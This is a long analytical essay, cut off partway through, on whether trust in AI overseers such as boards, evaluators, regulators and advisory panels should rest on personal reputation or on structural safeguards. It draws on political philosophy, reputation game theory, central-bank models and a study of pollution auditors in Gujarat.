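# Personal Reputation and Institutional Design as the Basis of Trust in AI Overseers

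## What AI overseers are and what trust in them can rest on

An AI overseer is a person or body whose job is to check a company that develops artificial intelligence. Some overseers sit inside the company, on its board or on a trust above the board. Others are external testing organisations, government agencies, or panels of experts that a company or government has invited to advise. Their work matters because hardly anyone else can do it. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, controls the model and holds its training records, test results and behaviour logs. A hospital, an insurer or a legislator can try the finished product and read what the company publishes. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell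 whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

More disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to keep many details confidential. Even if those details were published, interpreting them would take expertise, and most of that expertise is inside the companies, according to Fortune (2026). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* how developers also largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. An outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe therefore has to decide whom to trust.

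In a hypothetical case, two panels review a company's new AI models before release and publish a report on each. The company set up the first panel and can dissolve it at will, but its chair is a famous computer scientist with a long record of blunt criticism. The second panel's chair is an official almost nobody has heard of, and a statute stops the company from closing the panel or replacing the chair. Both panels publish a favourable report. Readers might trust the first report because they respect the scientist, and the second because the statute protects the official.

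### Four kinds of overseer

Company boards and trusts hold the strongest powers. A board can stop a release and dismiss the chief executive, and a body above the board may be able to choose or dismiss the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has the final say on OpenAI's model releases. Members of such bodies mostly depend on information from managers and evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore want serious or unresolved concerns from outside evaluators to reach the board or a similar body.

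Outside evaluators test models or examine a company's working practices, and report what they find. They can publish, though usually within the terms of a contract with the company, and they cannot block a release. An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside the company and so can see more, but cannot block a release either. Evaluators' access can still have large gaps. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by competent and financially independent auditors.

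Governments run both AI institutes and regulators. An institute does research, tests models and advises; the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union to work on how to evaluate advanced AI. A regulator can, where the law allows, demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Some proposals fall between the two. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a proposed US framework would require a government test before release but give the testers no power to block it, and that a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff to finish its tests on time.

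Advisory panels have the least formal power. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, spent nine months on a voluntary code. Such a panel's influence comes from its members' reputations, since ignoring well-known advisers may embarrass a company or ministry. The two hypothetical panels also have only advisory powers, because neither can stop a release, though the official's panel is the only one backed by a statute.

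### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trustworthiness means being competent, honest and reliable at a task. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, present these as indispensable standards for institutions as well as people. Trustworthiness depends on the task, since a scientist who is excellent at designing models may be a poor judge of a company's security against theft. Trust is the belief that someone is trustworthy, and it can be wrong in either direction. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives an example of each error: professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. On this view, people should trust the AI overseers that are trustworthy and mistrust the rest, so it makes no sense to aim simply for more trust.

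Trusting only those who deserve it is hard, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Pollsters can find out whom people trust, but the answers are not evidence of who deserves trust. O'Neill argues that people in complex societies must find indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, and that audit is one way to produce it. An AI overseer, like an auditor, gives outsiders indirect evidence about a company. But outsiders then need indirect evidence about the overseer as well.

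Believing an overseer is also different from acting on its verdict. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, draw this distinction for people's trust in AI systems, where attitudes and behaviour often diverge, and it applies to trust in overseers too. An insurer might believe every word of the scientist's report and still refuse to cover the model because the stakes are too high. A civil servant with no opinion of the official might rely on his report because procedure requires it.

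Legitimacy concerns authority and has two senses, which *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, expresses as two questions: why people put up with others' power over them, and whether they should. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* connects with the sociologist Max Weber, a body is legitimate if those it affects accept its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its authority is justified, whatever people think. The scientist's panel might be widely accepted even though it has no better claim to judge on the public's behalf than a company's invitation, while the official's panel can point to a statute and still meet with indifference or hostility.

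A trustworthy overseer can still lack legitimacy for part of what it does. A competent evaluator can measure how often a model helps a user towards a biological weapon, but how much of that risk a society should accept is not a technical question. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verifiers should not decide on their own which risks call for regulation. Lawmakers should set the criteria for that decision.

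### Trust in a person, an organisation or a structure

Personal reputation is what others expect of a named individual, given that individual's record. It helps an outsider because the record is evidence and because the individual has something to lose. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* relies heavily on the second reason. The company, which sells evaluations by prominent experts and so has an interest in the argument, claims that people who have spent decades building a public name are harder to pressure or capture. (An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees.) The argument has some merit, since a famous rater who distorts a finding risks credibility built over a career, while an anonymous one risks little. But this deterrent depends on somebody finding out, which is doubtful in AI oversight because the evidence that would expose the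 distortion usually stays inside the AI company.

Forum AI also describes its experts' reputations as a "structural safeguard". But a reputation leaves with the expert, so the phrase is better kept for a rule or arrangement that constrains any office-holder, such as a fixed term or a duty to publish.

Organisational reputation lies between personal reputation and institutional design. It is what others expect of an organisation regardless of who currently works there, and it can outlast any one member, though probably not a long run of bad appointments. O'Neill observes that people can reasonably distrust bank managers in general but trust a particular manager they know something about. The same holds for a testing organisation and its staff. Organisational reputations in AI are new and already disputed. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House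 officials and AI executives regard the existing safety and benchmarking groups as too close to the top companies, while people in the field reply that AI research has always been a small world.

Structure has a practical advantage for outsiders, who can read a statute or charter without knowing anyone involved. They need separate evidence to check whether the people in charge follow it. Reputation and structure also affect each other. A respected scientist has the most bargaining power before she agrees to chair an oversight panel, while the company still wants her name. If she refuses to serve until the company gives up its right to dissolve the panel, she uses her reputation to secure a rule that will protect her successors.

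### The main structural safeguards

Public auditors have worked on this problem for decades. In 2007 INTOSAI, the international organisation of the national offices that audit government spending, endorsed eight principles covering matters including tenure, access to documents, publication, follow-up and funding. Most of the safeguards now proposed for AI overseers have a counterpart in these principles.

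| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Appointment by someone other than the overseen company | The company picks a friendly or feeble overseer |
| Fixed terms, long enough to do the job | The overseer softens findings to keep the post from month to month |
| Removal protection: dismissal only for stated causes, such as misconduct | The company dismisses the overseer for an unwelcome finding |
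| Independent funding | The company cuts the budget, or the overseer goes easy on a paying client |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Ties of money, employment, family or friendship bias the overseer's judgement |
| Guaranteed access to models, records and staff | The company shows only what reflects well on it |
| The right to publish | The company buries bad findings |
| Review by another body | Nobody notices the overseer's own errors or capture |

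INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the current edition of that list, states in its preamble that no national audit office meets all of its detailed provisions. Independence comes in degrees even where governments have had a long time to build it. The first principle also calls for the rules to apply in practice as well as in law.

Current plans for AI oversight are weak on how overseers are appointed and funded. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, and similar state schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit rating before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. They propose that companies pay into a common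 fund and that a separate administrator assign the evaluators, which would remove the reward for leniency.

A company can withhold access to its models as well as money. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it model access and free usage. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat an evaluator as controlling such resources only if the provider cannot withdraw them at its discretion. An evaluator who needs the company's permission for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody makes a threat.

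Conflict-of-interest rules can require an overseer to disclose a tie, to stand aside from a decision because of it (recusal), or to wait a required period between working for a company and overseeing it (a cooling-off period). Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who move from a company to overseeing it and for people who move the other way. These rules work best on ties that someone can document, such as shares or a former job. They do much less about shared friends and a shared outlook, which Kalkar and colleagues also treat as a threat to scrutiny in a field this small.

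An evaluator that can test a model but has no right to publish its findings leaves the public no better informed. In its early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude, the organisation now called METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says the tests were not audits, partly for this reason. Practice has since changed. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports before publication but does not let them remove unfavourable results. However, this is SecureBio's own policy, and a developer that dislikes it can decline to work with the organisation.

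An overseer with secure tenure, its own money and full access may still do careless work, and those same protections make it hard to remove. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could review auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

Real bodies often have only some of these protections. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, gets its money through an irrevocable trust that Meta set up with an initial $130 million over six years. Meta cannot end a member's contract by itself, because separate trustees with fixed terms must consent. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the Board depends on Meta to keep topping up the trust. Meta could therefore still let the Board's money run out.

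### What a favourable report is worth

The less likely a flawed model is to get a favourable report, the more informative that report is. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models have a serious flaw, and that neither panel ever condemns a sound model. Suppose also that the scientist's panel catches nine in ten of the flawed models, while the official's panel, which has less talent, catches half. The table shows what follows from these hypothetical figures.

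| Panel | Flawed models that pass | All favourable reports | Share of favourable reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, reporting every flaw she finds | 20 | 820 | 2% |
| Scientist, softening half of her bad findings to keep the panel alive | 110 | 910 | 12% |
| Official, reporting every flaw he finds | 100 | 900 | 11% |

If the scientist is fearless, her report is much better than the official's. If the threat of dissolution leads her to soften half of what she finds, her report loses the advantage her skill gave it. The outsider cannot observe whether she softens her findings and has only her record to go on, most of which she built in jobs where the company had no power over her. The statute gives good reason to think that the company did not pressure the official by threatening his post, but no reason to think that he is good at finding flaws. If he found only one in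 five, 17% of his favourable reports would be wrong.

The power to dissolve a panel also does damage when every member is honest. A company could close a panel that was about to report a flaw and convene another. If it tried up to five equally skilled and candid panels, each missing flaws independently, about 82 of the 200 flawed models would end up with a favourable report, and about 9% of favourable reports would be wrong instead of 2%. The power also makes silence hard to interpret. If the scientist's panel publishes nothing, it may have found something, or the company may have lost interest in the panel. A legal duty to report by a set date would reduce this ambiguity.

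Suppose both chairs resign. The official's successor has the same protection and duties, and if whoever makes the appointment takes the same care, the share of wrong reports stays near 11%. The outsider knew little about the old chair, so loses little by the change. The company chooses the scientist's successor. If the new chair finds half the flaws and softens half of those findings, 150 flawed models pass among 950 favourable reports, or 16%. An outsider who had believed the scientist was fearless must raise their estimate from 2% to 16%, although no rule has changed.

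The scientist can warn the public by resigning openly, and reporters will listen to her reasons. While she stays, the possibility that she might resign gives her some influence over the company. But she can resign only once, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from explaining why. The official's resignation would not make the news, so he needs to put whatever he has to say about the company in his reports.

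## Arguments from political philosophy and economic models

A government or company that wants honest oversight can select people who would do the job well even if nobody checked on them, or it can constrain the office so that even a mediocre or self-interested holder does the job tolerably well. In the hypothetical case of the two panels, the scientist's relies almost wholly on selection and the official's mostly on constraint. Philosophers were debating the balance between selection and constraint long before AI companies existed, and economists have modeled it quantitatively. Their work can show what would have to be true for a reputation or a rule to keep an overseer honest, but not how real AI overseers behave.

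### Offices designed for knaves

The classic argument for constraint comes from the Scottish philosopher Hume, who endorsed the maxim in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave. He reasoned that people have no security if their liberties depend on their rulers' goodwill. Hume did not think that most people are knaves, and he called it strange that a maxim should be true in politics and false in fact. He thought this happened because people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains an individual, but a party member can count on the party's approval for whatever helps the party, and soon learns to ignore its opponents. An assembly also decides by majority, so if most members act from self-interest, the whole assembly acts as if no member cared about the public.

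This is a problem for panels of distinguished people. Each member may have a reputation to lose, but being lenient won't damage it if the colleagues whose opinion matters to them all think leniency is reasonable. That could easily happen in a field as small as AI evaluation.

Hume's own main example, the British constitution, qualifies the maxim because, as he described it, it needed a few people who were not knaves. The House of Commons controlled the money and could, he thought, have taken every power from the Crown. It held back partly because the Crown had offices to give to members, and partly because the Crown had the help of honest and disinterested members, without whom it could not win votes. Hume also saw a difficulty in giving power to a single person. Kings and ministers differ in ambition, ability, courage and popularity, so a power that is too great in one person's hands may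 be too small in the next person's. An oversight body built around one famous chair has the same problem, because nobody can judge how much formal power it needs without knowing who will hold the post later.

James Madison, defending the proposed US constitution in *Federalist 51* (1788), wanted to give the people in each branch of government the means and the personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition would counteract ambition. The office-holders need not be virtuous, but they must care about the powers of their own office. Madison added that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. Judges whose salaries depended on the legislature would be independent only in name. A company that appoints and pays its overseer breaks both rules.

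Madison made an exception for judges that suits AI overseers rather well. Because judges need unusual qualifications, he thought they should be appointed by whatever method best finds qualified people, even if another branch does the choosing. He expected permanent tenure to soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. AI oversight also needs rare skills, and AI companies may be among the few organisations able to recognise them. On Madison's reasoning, a company's part in choosing an overseer does less harm if the company cannot undo the choice. The reasoning fails for short, renewable appointments, since an overseer who wants another term still has to please the company.

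Ambition also does little to protect a weak office, since an ambitious member of an advisory panel with no budget or powers has more reason to seek a better post than to fight for the panel. Strong powers create a different problem. Madison doubted that an absolute veto for the president would be safe or sufficient, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A committee whose only power is to block the release of an AI model may similarly hesitate to use it over real but not catastrophic faults.

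### Distrust as a source of trust

Hume and Madison wanted to prevent misrule, and two later writers argued that the same precautions also make trust possible. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the Polish sociologist Sztompka (1997) held that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions, since people will more readily risk trusting others if they know that a remedy exists. Sztompka thought this works best when officials keep the remedies in the background and use them only after serious breaches. The criminologist Braithwaite (1998) argued similarly that if institutions contain enough distrust, people can more safely trust each other in daily life. Braithwaite gives the example of a jury of twelve, whose size guards against the possibility that some jurors are corruptible without casting suspicion on anyone in particular.

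The distrust built into an institution's design is different from citizens' distrust of the institution. Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, regards citizens' distrust of government as a threat to democratic politics, while theorists have generally thought the "liberal distrust" of constitution-makers beneficial. Strict rules against bribery do not imply that the public should suspect an AI overseer of taking bribes.

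Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applied these ideas to the people who oversee AI systems, while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Some overseers take part in the decisions an AI system supports, like a doctor who weighs its diagnosis. Others, such as auditors, review decisions afterwards, and their role is closer to that of someone who checks an AI developer. Both groups may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux distilled six principles from Sztompka's list of twelve democratic principles. The table gives the effects Laux expects these six to have on auditors and reviewers.

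| Principle | What it involves | Effect on incentives | Effect on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the oversight works | Better | Better |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors | Better | Possibly worse |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together | Better | Possibly better |
| Limited powers | Separate bodies that check each other | Better | Possibly better |
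| Accountability in law | Appeals, complaints and perhaps liability | Better | Better |
| Transparency | Publishing how the oversight works and performs | Better | Better |

These entries are expectations based on argument, and nobody has measured them. Laux is confident about every effect on incentives but unsure about half of the effects on competence. For example, rotation stops an auditor from softening a report to win the next contract, but it also removes people who have just learned how a company's systems work. Groups can pool knowledge, but two members are too few for that, and larger groups sometimes amplify their members' errors.

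The principle of justification comes closest to addressing overseers' skill. Laux, following Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, wants experiments that test whether human overseers catch errors. For an AI overseer, that could mean planting a flaw in a model and publishing how often the evaluators find it. Outsiders would then have evidence of the evaluators' competence, which they can't get from a famous name or a statute.

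### Why the public needs an authority

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) starts from the fact that most people cannot examine an AI system and often do not know when one is affecting them. Knowles and Richards argue that standard accounts of trust describe someone who assesses another party, decides whether to take a risk and then acts. A member of the public lacks the expertise to make the assessment, cannot tell what the risks are, and usually has no practical way to refuse. People can therefore trust AI only as they trust medicine or banking, by believing that somebody competent sets rules and punishes those who break them. They need assurance from expert auditors who have real power. Knowles and Richards think it is harmful to explain to the public how a model works, because this implies that people should judge it themselves.

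Knowles and Richards, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, argue that trust in institutions is stronger when checks and balances limit the powerful than when it depends on their benevolence. Individuals still matter because people form an impression of an institution from the representatives they see. Knowles and Richards use the term "facework" for conduct that visibly draws on the institution's rules. For example, a chair does facework when she announces that a model has failed, names the standard it failed and says what will happen next. Asking people to rely on her good name doesn't count, however good her reputation is, because it doesn't draw on the institution's rules.

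The argument is persuasive about why the public needs some authority, but less helpful for deciding which one deserves trust. A certification scheme with confident spokespeople and a few well-publicised rejections might win wide trust while missing most flaws.

### What strict rules may do to honest people

The most serious objection to designing for knaves comes from the economist Bruno Frey. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) begin with the two usual arguments for strict constitutions. One is Hume's. The other requires only that harm grow faster than misconduct, so it holds even if knaves are rare. If harm equals the square of misconduct, and nine out of ten officials misbehave to degree 1 and the tenth to degree 10, the tenth causes 100 of the 109 units of harm. Rules suited to the average official would leave almost all of the harm in place.

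Frey and colleagues reply that both arguments take people's motives as fixed. They argue that a constitution written for knaves tends to crowd out civic virtue, so it may create some of the misconduct it assumes. Someone who has declared every gift out of duty may, after enough forms and threats, declare only what the form demands. People with a strong sense of duty may also decline to apply. Bowles makes the same point with a case from Haifa, where lateness increased after day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late.

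Bohnet and Frey developed a model in which people keep their contracts when enforcement is strong or weak, but not when it is moderate. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction. When enforcement is weak, people deal only with those they have reason to trust, which gives people a reason to be trustworthy. Moderate enforcement can make people less cautious without deterring cheats. An oversight body's unenforced conflict-of-interest policy may have the same effect if it leads outsiders to stop asking who the body's members used to work for.

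The force of Frey's objection depends on whom a rule restrains. Removal protection and separate funding restrain the company. They do not imply distrust of the overseer, and it is hard to see how they would weaken her sense of duty. Targets, time sheets and compulsory sign-offs restrain the overseer and are much more likely to do the damage Frey describes. Rules on recusal and cooling-off periods also restrain the overseer, but they apply to everyone in the post, so they do not single anyone out. Arguably, they even help keep people honest, because power brings temptations that few people meet in private life. For example, a company is less likely to tempt an official with a job offer if he cannot work there for two years after leaving office.

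### Rules, judgement and the limits of checking

Immanuel Kant pointed out that applying rules must at some point take judgement, because if every rule needed a further rule to apply it, the series would never end. The official's statute might allow his dismissal only for misconduct, but someone must decide whether talking to a journalist counts. If there is a duty to report serious flaws, someone must decide which flaws are serious. Rules still narrow the choice, since a minister who wants to dismiss the official must at least find something that looks like misconduct, and may have to defend the claim in court. But whether the rule protects anyone then depends on the judge's competence and honesty.

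O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that no guarantee is complete, so every safeguard ultimately rests on trust in somebody. Auditors examine accounts and police officers investigate crimes, but the public has to trust the auditors and the police. An accreditation body that reviews AI auditors is useful, but outsiders still have to decide whether to trust the accreditation body. Brennan (2018), in *Trust, adjudication and the quis custodiet problem*, treats the old question of who guards the guardians as in a sense the central one for public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies politics.

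Adding more checks will not necessarily lead people to trust the right overseers, for two reasons that O'Neill gives. First, checking can damage the work itself, since inspectors tend to choose indicators that are easy to measure, and professionals then work to those indicators. Schools, for instance, had a reason to choose whichever exam board set the easier papers. An AI evaluator judged on the number of tests it completed would have a similar reason to run many shallow ones. Second, checking can produce information that outsiders cannot use. In the lecture on auditors, O'Neill describes consent forms so complicated that patients sign without understanding them, which protects the hospital from liability but tells the patient very little. A safety report of several hundred pages could similarly protect an AI company while telling the public very little.

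O'Neill also notes that reported trust in British institutions fell while formal accountability expanded. This is weak evidence, because much else changed in those years and O'Neill doubts elsewhere in the lectures that polls measure how people really place their trust. O'Neill's proposed remedy, "intelligent accountability", is more persuasive. Institutions would account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to assess it and report on it. This needs both strategies, because somebody has to select people with the right experience and something has to keep them independent.

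Knowles and Richards want the public to rely on the experts' verdict, whereas O'Neill wants non-experts to also have some intelligible evidence about the experts. O'Neill's standard seems better for insurers and legislators, who have to choose among several would-be authorities on AI.

### When authority belongs to the leader

The sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known account of what happens when trust depends on one person. He distinguished three reasons people accept authority: it follows enacted rules, it follows long custom, or they believe a particular leader has exceptional gifts. He called the third kind charismatic authority and thought it unstable, because the leader must keep proving those gifts and may lose the followers after repeated failures.

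The leader's departure causes a crisis. According to Weber, the followers may search for someone with the same qualities, let the old leader or the staff name a successor, treat the leader's gift as hereditary, or attach it to an office. The Catholic priesthood is an example of the last, since a sacrament is valid whatever the priest's character. Each solution turns personal authority into something closer to custom or law, a process Weber called routinisation. The staff usually press for it because their livelihoods and their cause depend on the organisation's survival, and the authority lapses if they fail.

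An expert's reputation differs somewhat from charisma because the scientist's standing rests on a record that other scientists can examine, and a successor might have an equally good one. But few of the people who rely on her panel have examined that record, so for them the difference may be small. Weber's account suggests writing down her methods, standards and powers while she is still there, since her successor will have less authority to persuade anyone to adopt them. It also suggests that writing them down will change the panel, because written procedures can preserve her tests but probably not her readiness to embarrass the company.

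### How long a career keeps an overseer honest

Economists usually model reputation as a repeated game. In each period an overseer can report honestly or collude with the company. Collusion brings a one-off gain, g. A reputation for honesty brings the overseer a value v in every period, in fees, invitations and respect, but it disappears for good once the overseer colludes. People generally value future benefits less than present ones, so a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each benefit for every period the overseer must wait. The overseer stays honest if the gain is no greater than the reputation it would destroy:

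g ≤ δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. An overseer with an endless career therefore refuses any bribe worth up to nine times the value of one period's reputation. With only two periods left after the present one, the sum falls to 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71.

| Periods left after this one | Largest gain the overseer refuses |
|---|---|
| No end in sight | 9 |
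| 10 | 5.86 |
| 5 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| None | 0 |

As an overseer nears retirement, concern for her reputation restrains her less and less, and eventually not at all. She can be safe to trust at fifty and a poor risk in her last year of work, even if her record is the same. A single long, fixed term frees her from having to please anyone to win reappointment, but it also creates a known final period in which this restraint is weaker. The restraint weakens less if her good name will still be valuable in whatever she does next.

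A job offer works like a bribe, except that nobody has to hide it. Suppose the company hints that it would give a lenient overseer a job worth 5 more than her other prospects. With an endless career she would refuse, but with five periods left she would accept, because 5 is more than 3.69. A cooling-off rule that delayed the job by two periods would cut its present value to 5 × 0.81, or 4.05, which is still enough to tempt her. In this model, the delay alone has little effect. Cooling-off rules must work mainly by making the promise less believable, since the company may not want her after the delay, once it has its favourable report. If she has already decided to join the company, she may have no reputation as an overseer left to protect. The offer makes her stricter only if the company wants to hire people known for finding flaws.

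The calculation so far assumes that outsiders always discover collusion. If they discover it only with probability p, the most that an endless career can deter is p × 9. When p is 0.2, that is 1.8, only slightly more than for someone with two periods left whose collusion would certainly be discovered. The greatest weakness of personal reputation in AI oversight is that discovery is doubtful. Rules that raise p, such as guaranteed publication or a second review, therefore make the overseer's reputation a stronger restraint.

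A reputation has value only because people expect it to predict future conduct. If everybody knew that the overseer cared only about gain, nobody would believe her in the last period. She would then have no reputation to protect in the period before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a little uncertainty can prevent this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If outsiders think a player might be cooperative by nature, even a selfish player gains by cooperating until near the end. For oversight, this means that a few honest people in the profession can help to discipline the others. It also means that a spotless record is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because honest and selfish overseers behave alike until the end is near or the bribe is large enough.

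### A name that outlasts its owner

An organisation can outlast the people who run it, which suggests a way round the last-period problem. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps imagined a firm whose owners each work for a short time and then sell the firm's name to a successor. Clients trust the name as long as no owner has abused their trust. With the numbers used above, an unblemished name brings in 1 every period from the next one on, which is worth 9 today. An individual has nothing to lose on her last day, but an owner who colludes on hers loses 9, because nobody will buy a disgraced name. She has this incentive even though she will never deal with the future clients herself.

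In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Steven Tadelis studied a market in which owners can buy and sell business names. He found that owners near retirement have as strong an incentive to work hard as young owners do, but that able buyers cannot outbid less able ones for a good name. Some mediocre owners therefore end up with excellent names, so a good name may be poor evidence of its owner's ability, even if it gives the owner a reason to work hard.

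AI overseers meet few of the conditions for this mechanism. Neither the director of a nonprofit evaluator nor a civil servant can sell the organisation's name when they leave. They may care deeply about what happens to the organisation after them, but that restraint comes from their character, so the organisation must still rely on selecting the right people. It could partly replace the sale price with deferred pay, which a former director would forfeit if a past report turned out to be dishonest.

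The incentive to protect a firm's name also depends on timing and expectations. If collusion comes to light ten years later, the owner has already sold at full price. If a disgraced firm can cheaply reopen under a new name, losing the old one is a small penalty. A name has value only while buyers expect future clients to care about it, so a general loss of confidence in AI evaluation could destroy the incentive even for evaluators who had done nothing wrong.

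Kreps was especially interested in events that no contract had foreseen. Clients cannot tell whether a firm has kept its word in such cases if nobody knows what its word required. His answer was that the firm should adopt a simple principle and apply it even where it fits badly, so that outsiders can see whether the firm has followed it. Unlike a promise to act responsibly, SecureBio's rule that developers may not remove unfavourable results from its reports has roughly this form.

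Tadelis's results also depend on clients not noticing when a name changes hands. In AI evaluation they generally notice, because the departure of a well-known director makes the news. The name's value afterwards depends on whether outsiders had trusted the organisation's procedures or the director.

### The cautious central banker

Monetary policy is where economists have compared selection and constraint most exactly. The problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977 and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed in 1983, is that a government may do better by promising low inflation and then breaking the promise. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Output rises above its normal level only if inflation turns out higher than expected. The government would like output to be k above normal, and it gives this aim a weight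 of λ compared with keeping inflation at zero. It wants to minimise the loss

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Wages are already in place when the government acts, so it treats πᵉ as given. Differentiating with respect to π and setting the result to zero gives

2π + 2λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0

But people understand the government's position and expect what it will do, so πᵉ equals π. The bracket then reduces to −k, and the equation becomes

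π = λk

This is the inflation bias. If λ is 1 and k is 2, inflation is 2% and output is no higher than normal, because nobody is surprised. The loss is 4 + 4 = 8. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would lose only 4. The extra loss arises only because the government chooses after other people have committed themselves, not because anyone is corrupt or foolish.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed reducing inflation bias by choosing a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. A banker who places a weight of 0.25 on output produces an inflation bias of 0.25 × 2, or 0.5%.

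The cost appears when shocks hit the economy. Suppose that a random shock ε, which averages zero, adds to output after people have agreed their wages. A banker whose weight is λ′ then chooses

π = λ′k − λ′ε / (1 + λ′)

and a share 1 / (1 + λ′) of the shock reaches output. The government would have let through half of a slump. The cautious banker lets through four-fifths, and a banker who cared only about inflation would let through all of it. Rogoff showed that the best appointee is therefore more cautious than the government, but not completely so.

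In 1995, Carl Walsh proposed a structural alternative, a contract under which the central banker pays a penalty of 2λk for each percentage point of inflation, which comes to 4 in this example. The penalty exactly cancels the temptation to inflate and leaves the response to shocks unchanged, so the government can appoint an ordinary banker who shares its preferences. The table compares the loss under these arrangements, measured by the government's preferences, when shocks have a variance of 4.

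| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker who shares the government's weight of 1 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Cautious banker (0.25), secure in the post | 0.5% | 80% | 6.97 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation, secure in the post | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| Cautious banker (0.25), whom the government can dismiss at will | 2% | 50% | 10 |
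| Ordinary banker under Walsh's contract | 0% | 50% | 6 |

The fourth row shows why selecting a cautious banker is not enough. Suppose people believe in her and agree wages on the assumption of 0.5% inflation. If no shock occurs, the government's loss is 4.25 if it keeps her, but about 3.1 if it replaces her with someone who will choose 1.25%. The government is therefore tempted to dismiss her once wages are agreed. People can foresee this, so they expect 2% from the beginning, and her appointment achieves nothing. Rogoff's remedy works only if the government cannot dismiss the banker at will. Secure tenure would not help if she shared the government's preferences, since she would then choose 2% anyway.

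Walsh's contract ranks best in the table, but it has a similar gap. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that the government has to enforce the penalty and has the same reason to waive it as it had to inflate. The contract also needs a number that both sides accept. Inflation has a published index, but there is no agreed measure of how much danger an AI overseer has let through, so such a contract would be hard to write for an overseer.

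An AI company can face a similar temptation. Before training a model, it may sincerely promise not to release anything dangerous. Once the model is ready and the money is spent and a rival is about to launch, the company has strong reasons to interpret the test results favorably. The algebra does not carry over, because the company profits from a release whether or not it surprises anyone. But an overseer more cautious than the company can still hold it to its promise, though this will sometimes delay a model that would have been safe or urgently useful. The scientist in the hypothetical case, with her long record of blunt criticism, is such an overseer. The point about dismissal also applies, because the company can dissolve her panel in the week before a launch. A rival or an insurer trying to predict the decision would therefore do better to study the company's preferences than hers.

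## Experiments on auditors, disclosure and control

If the theory is right, an overseer's reports depend on who can hire and fire her as well as on her character. This is hard to test because outsiders rarely have their own measurements of what she reports on. Four economists obtained such measurements for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, so they could count how often auditors gave false reports under two sets of rules.

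### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for work that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

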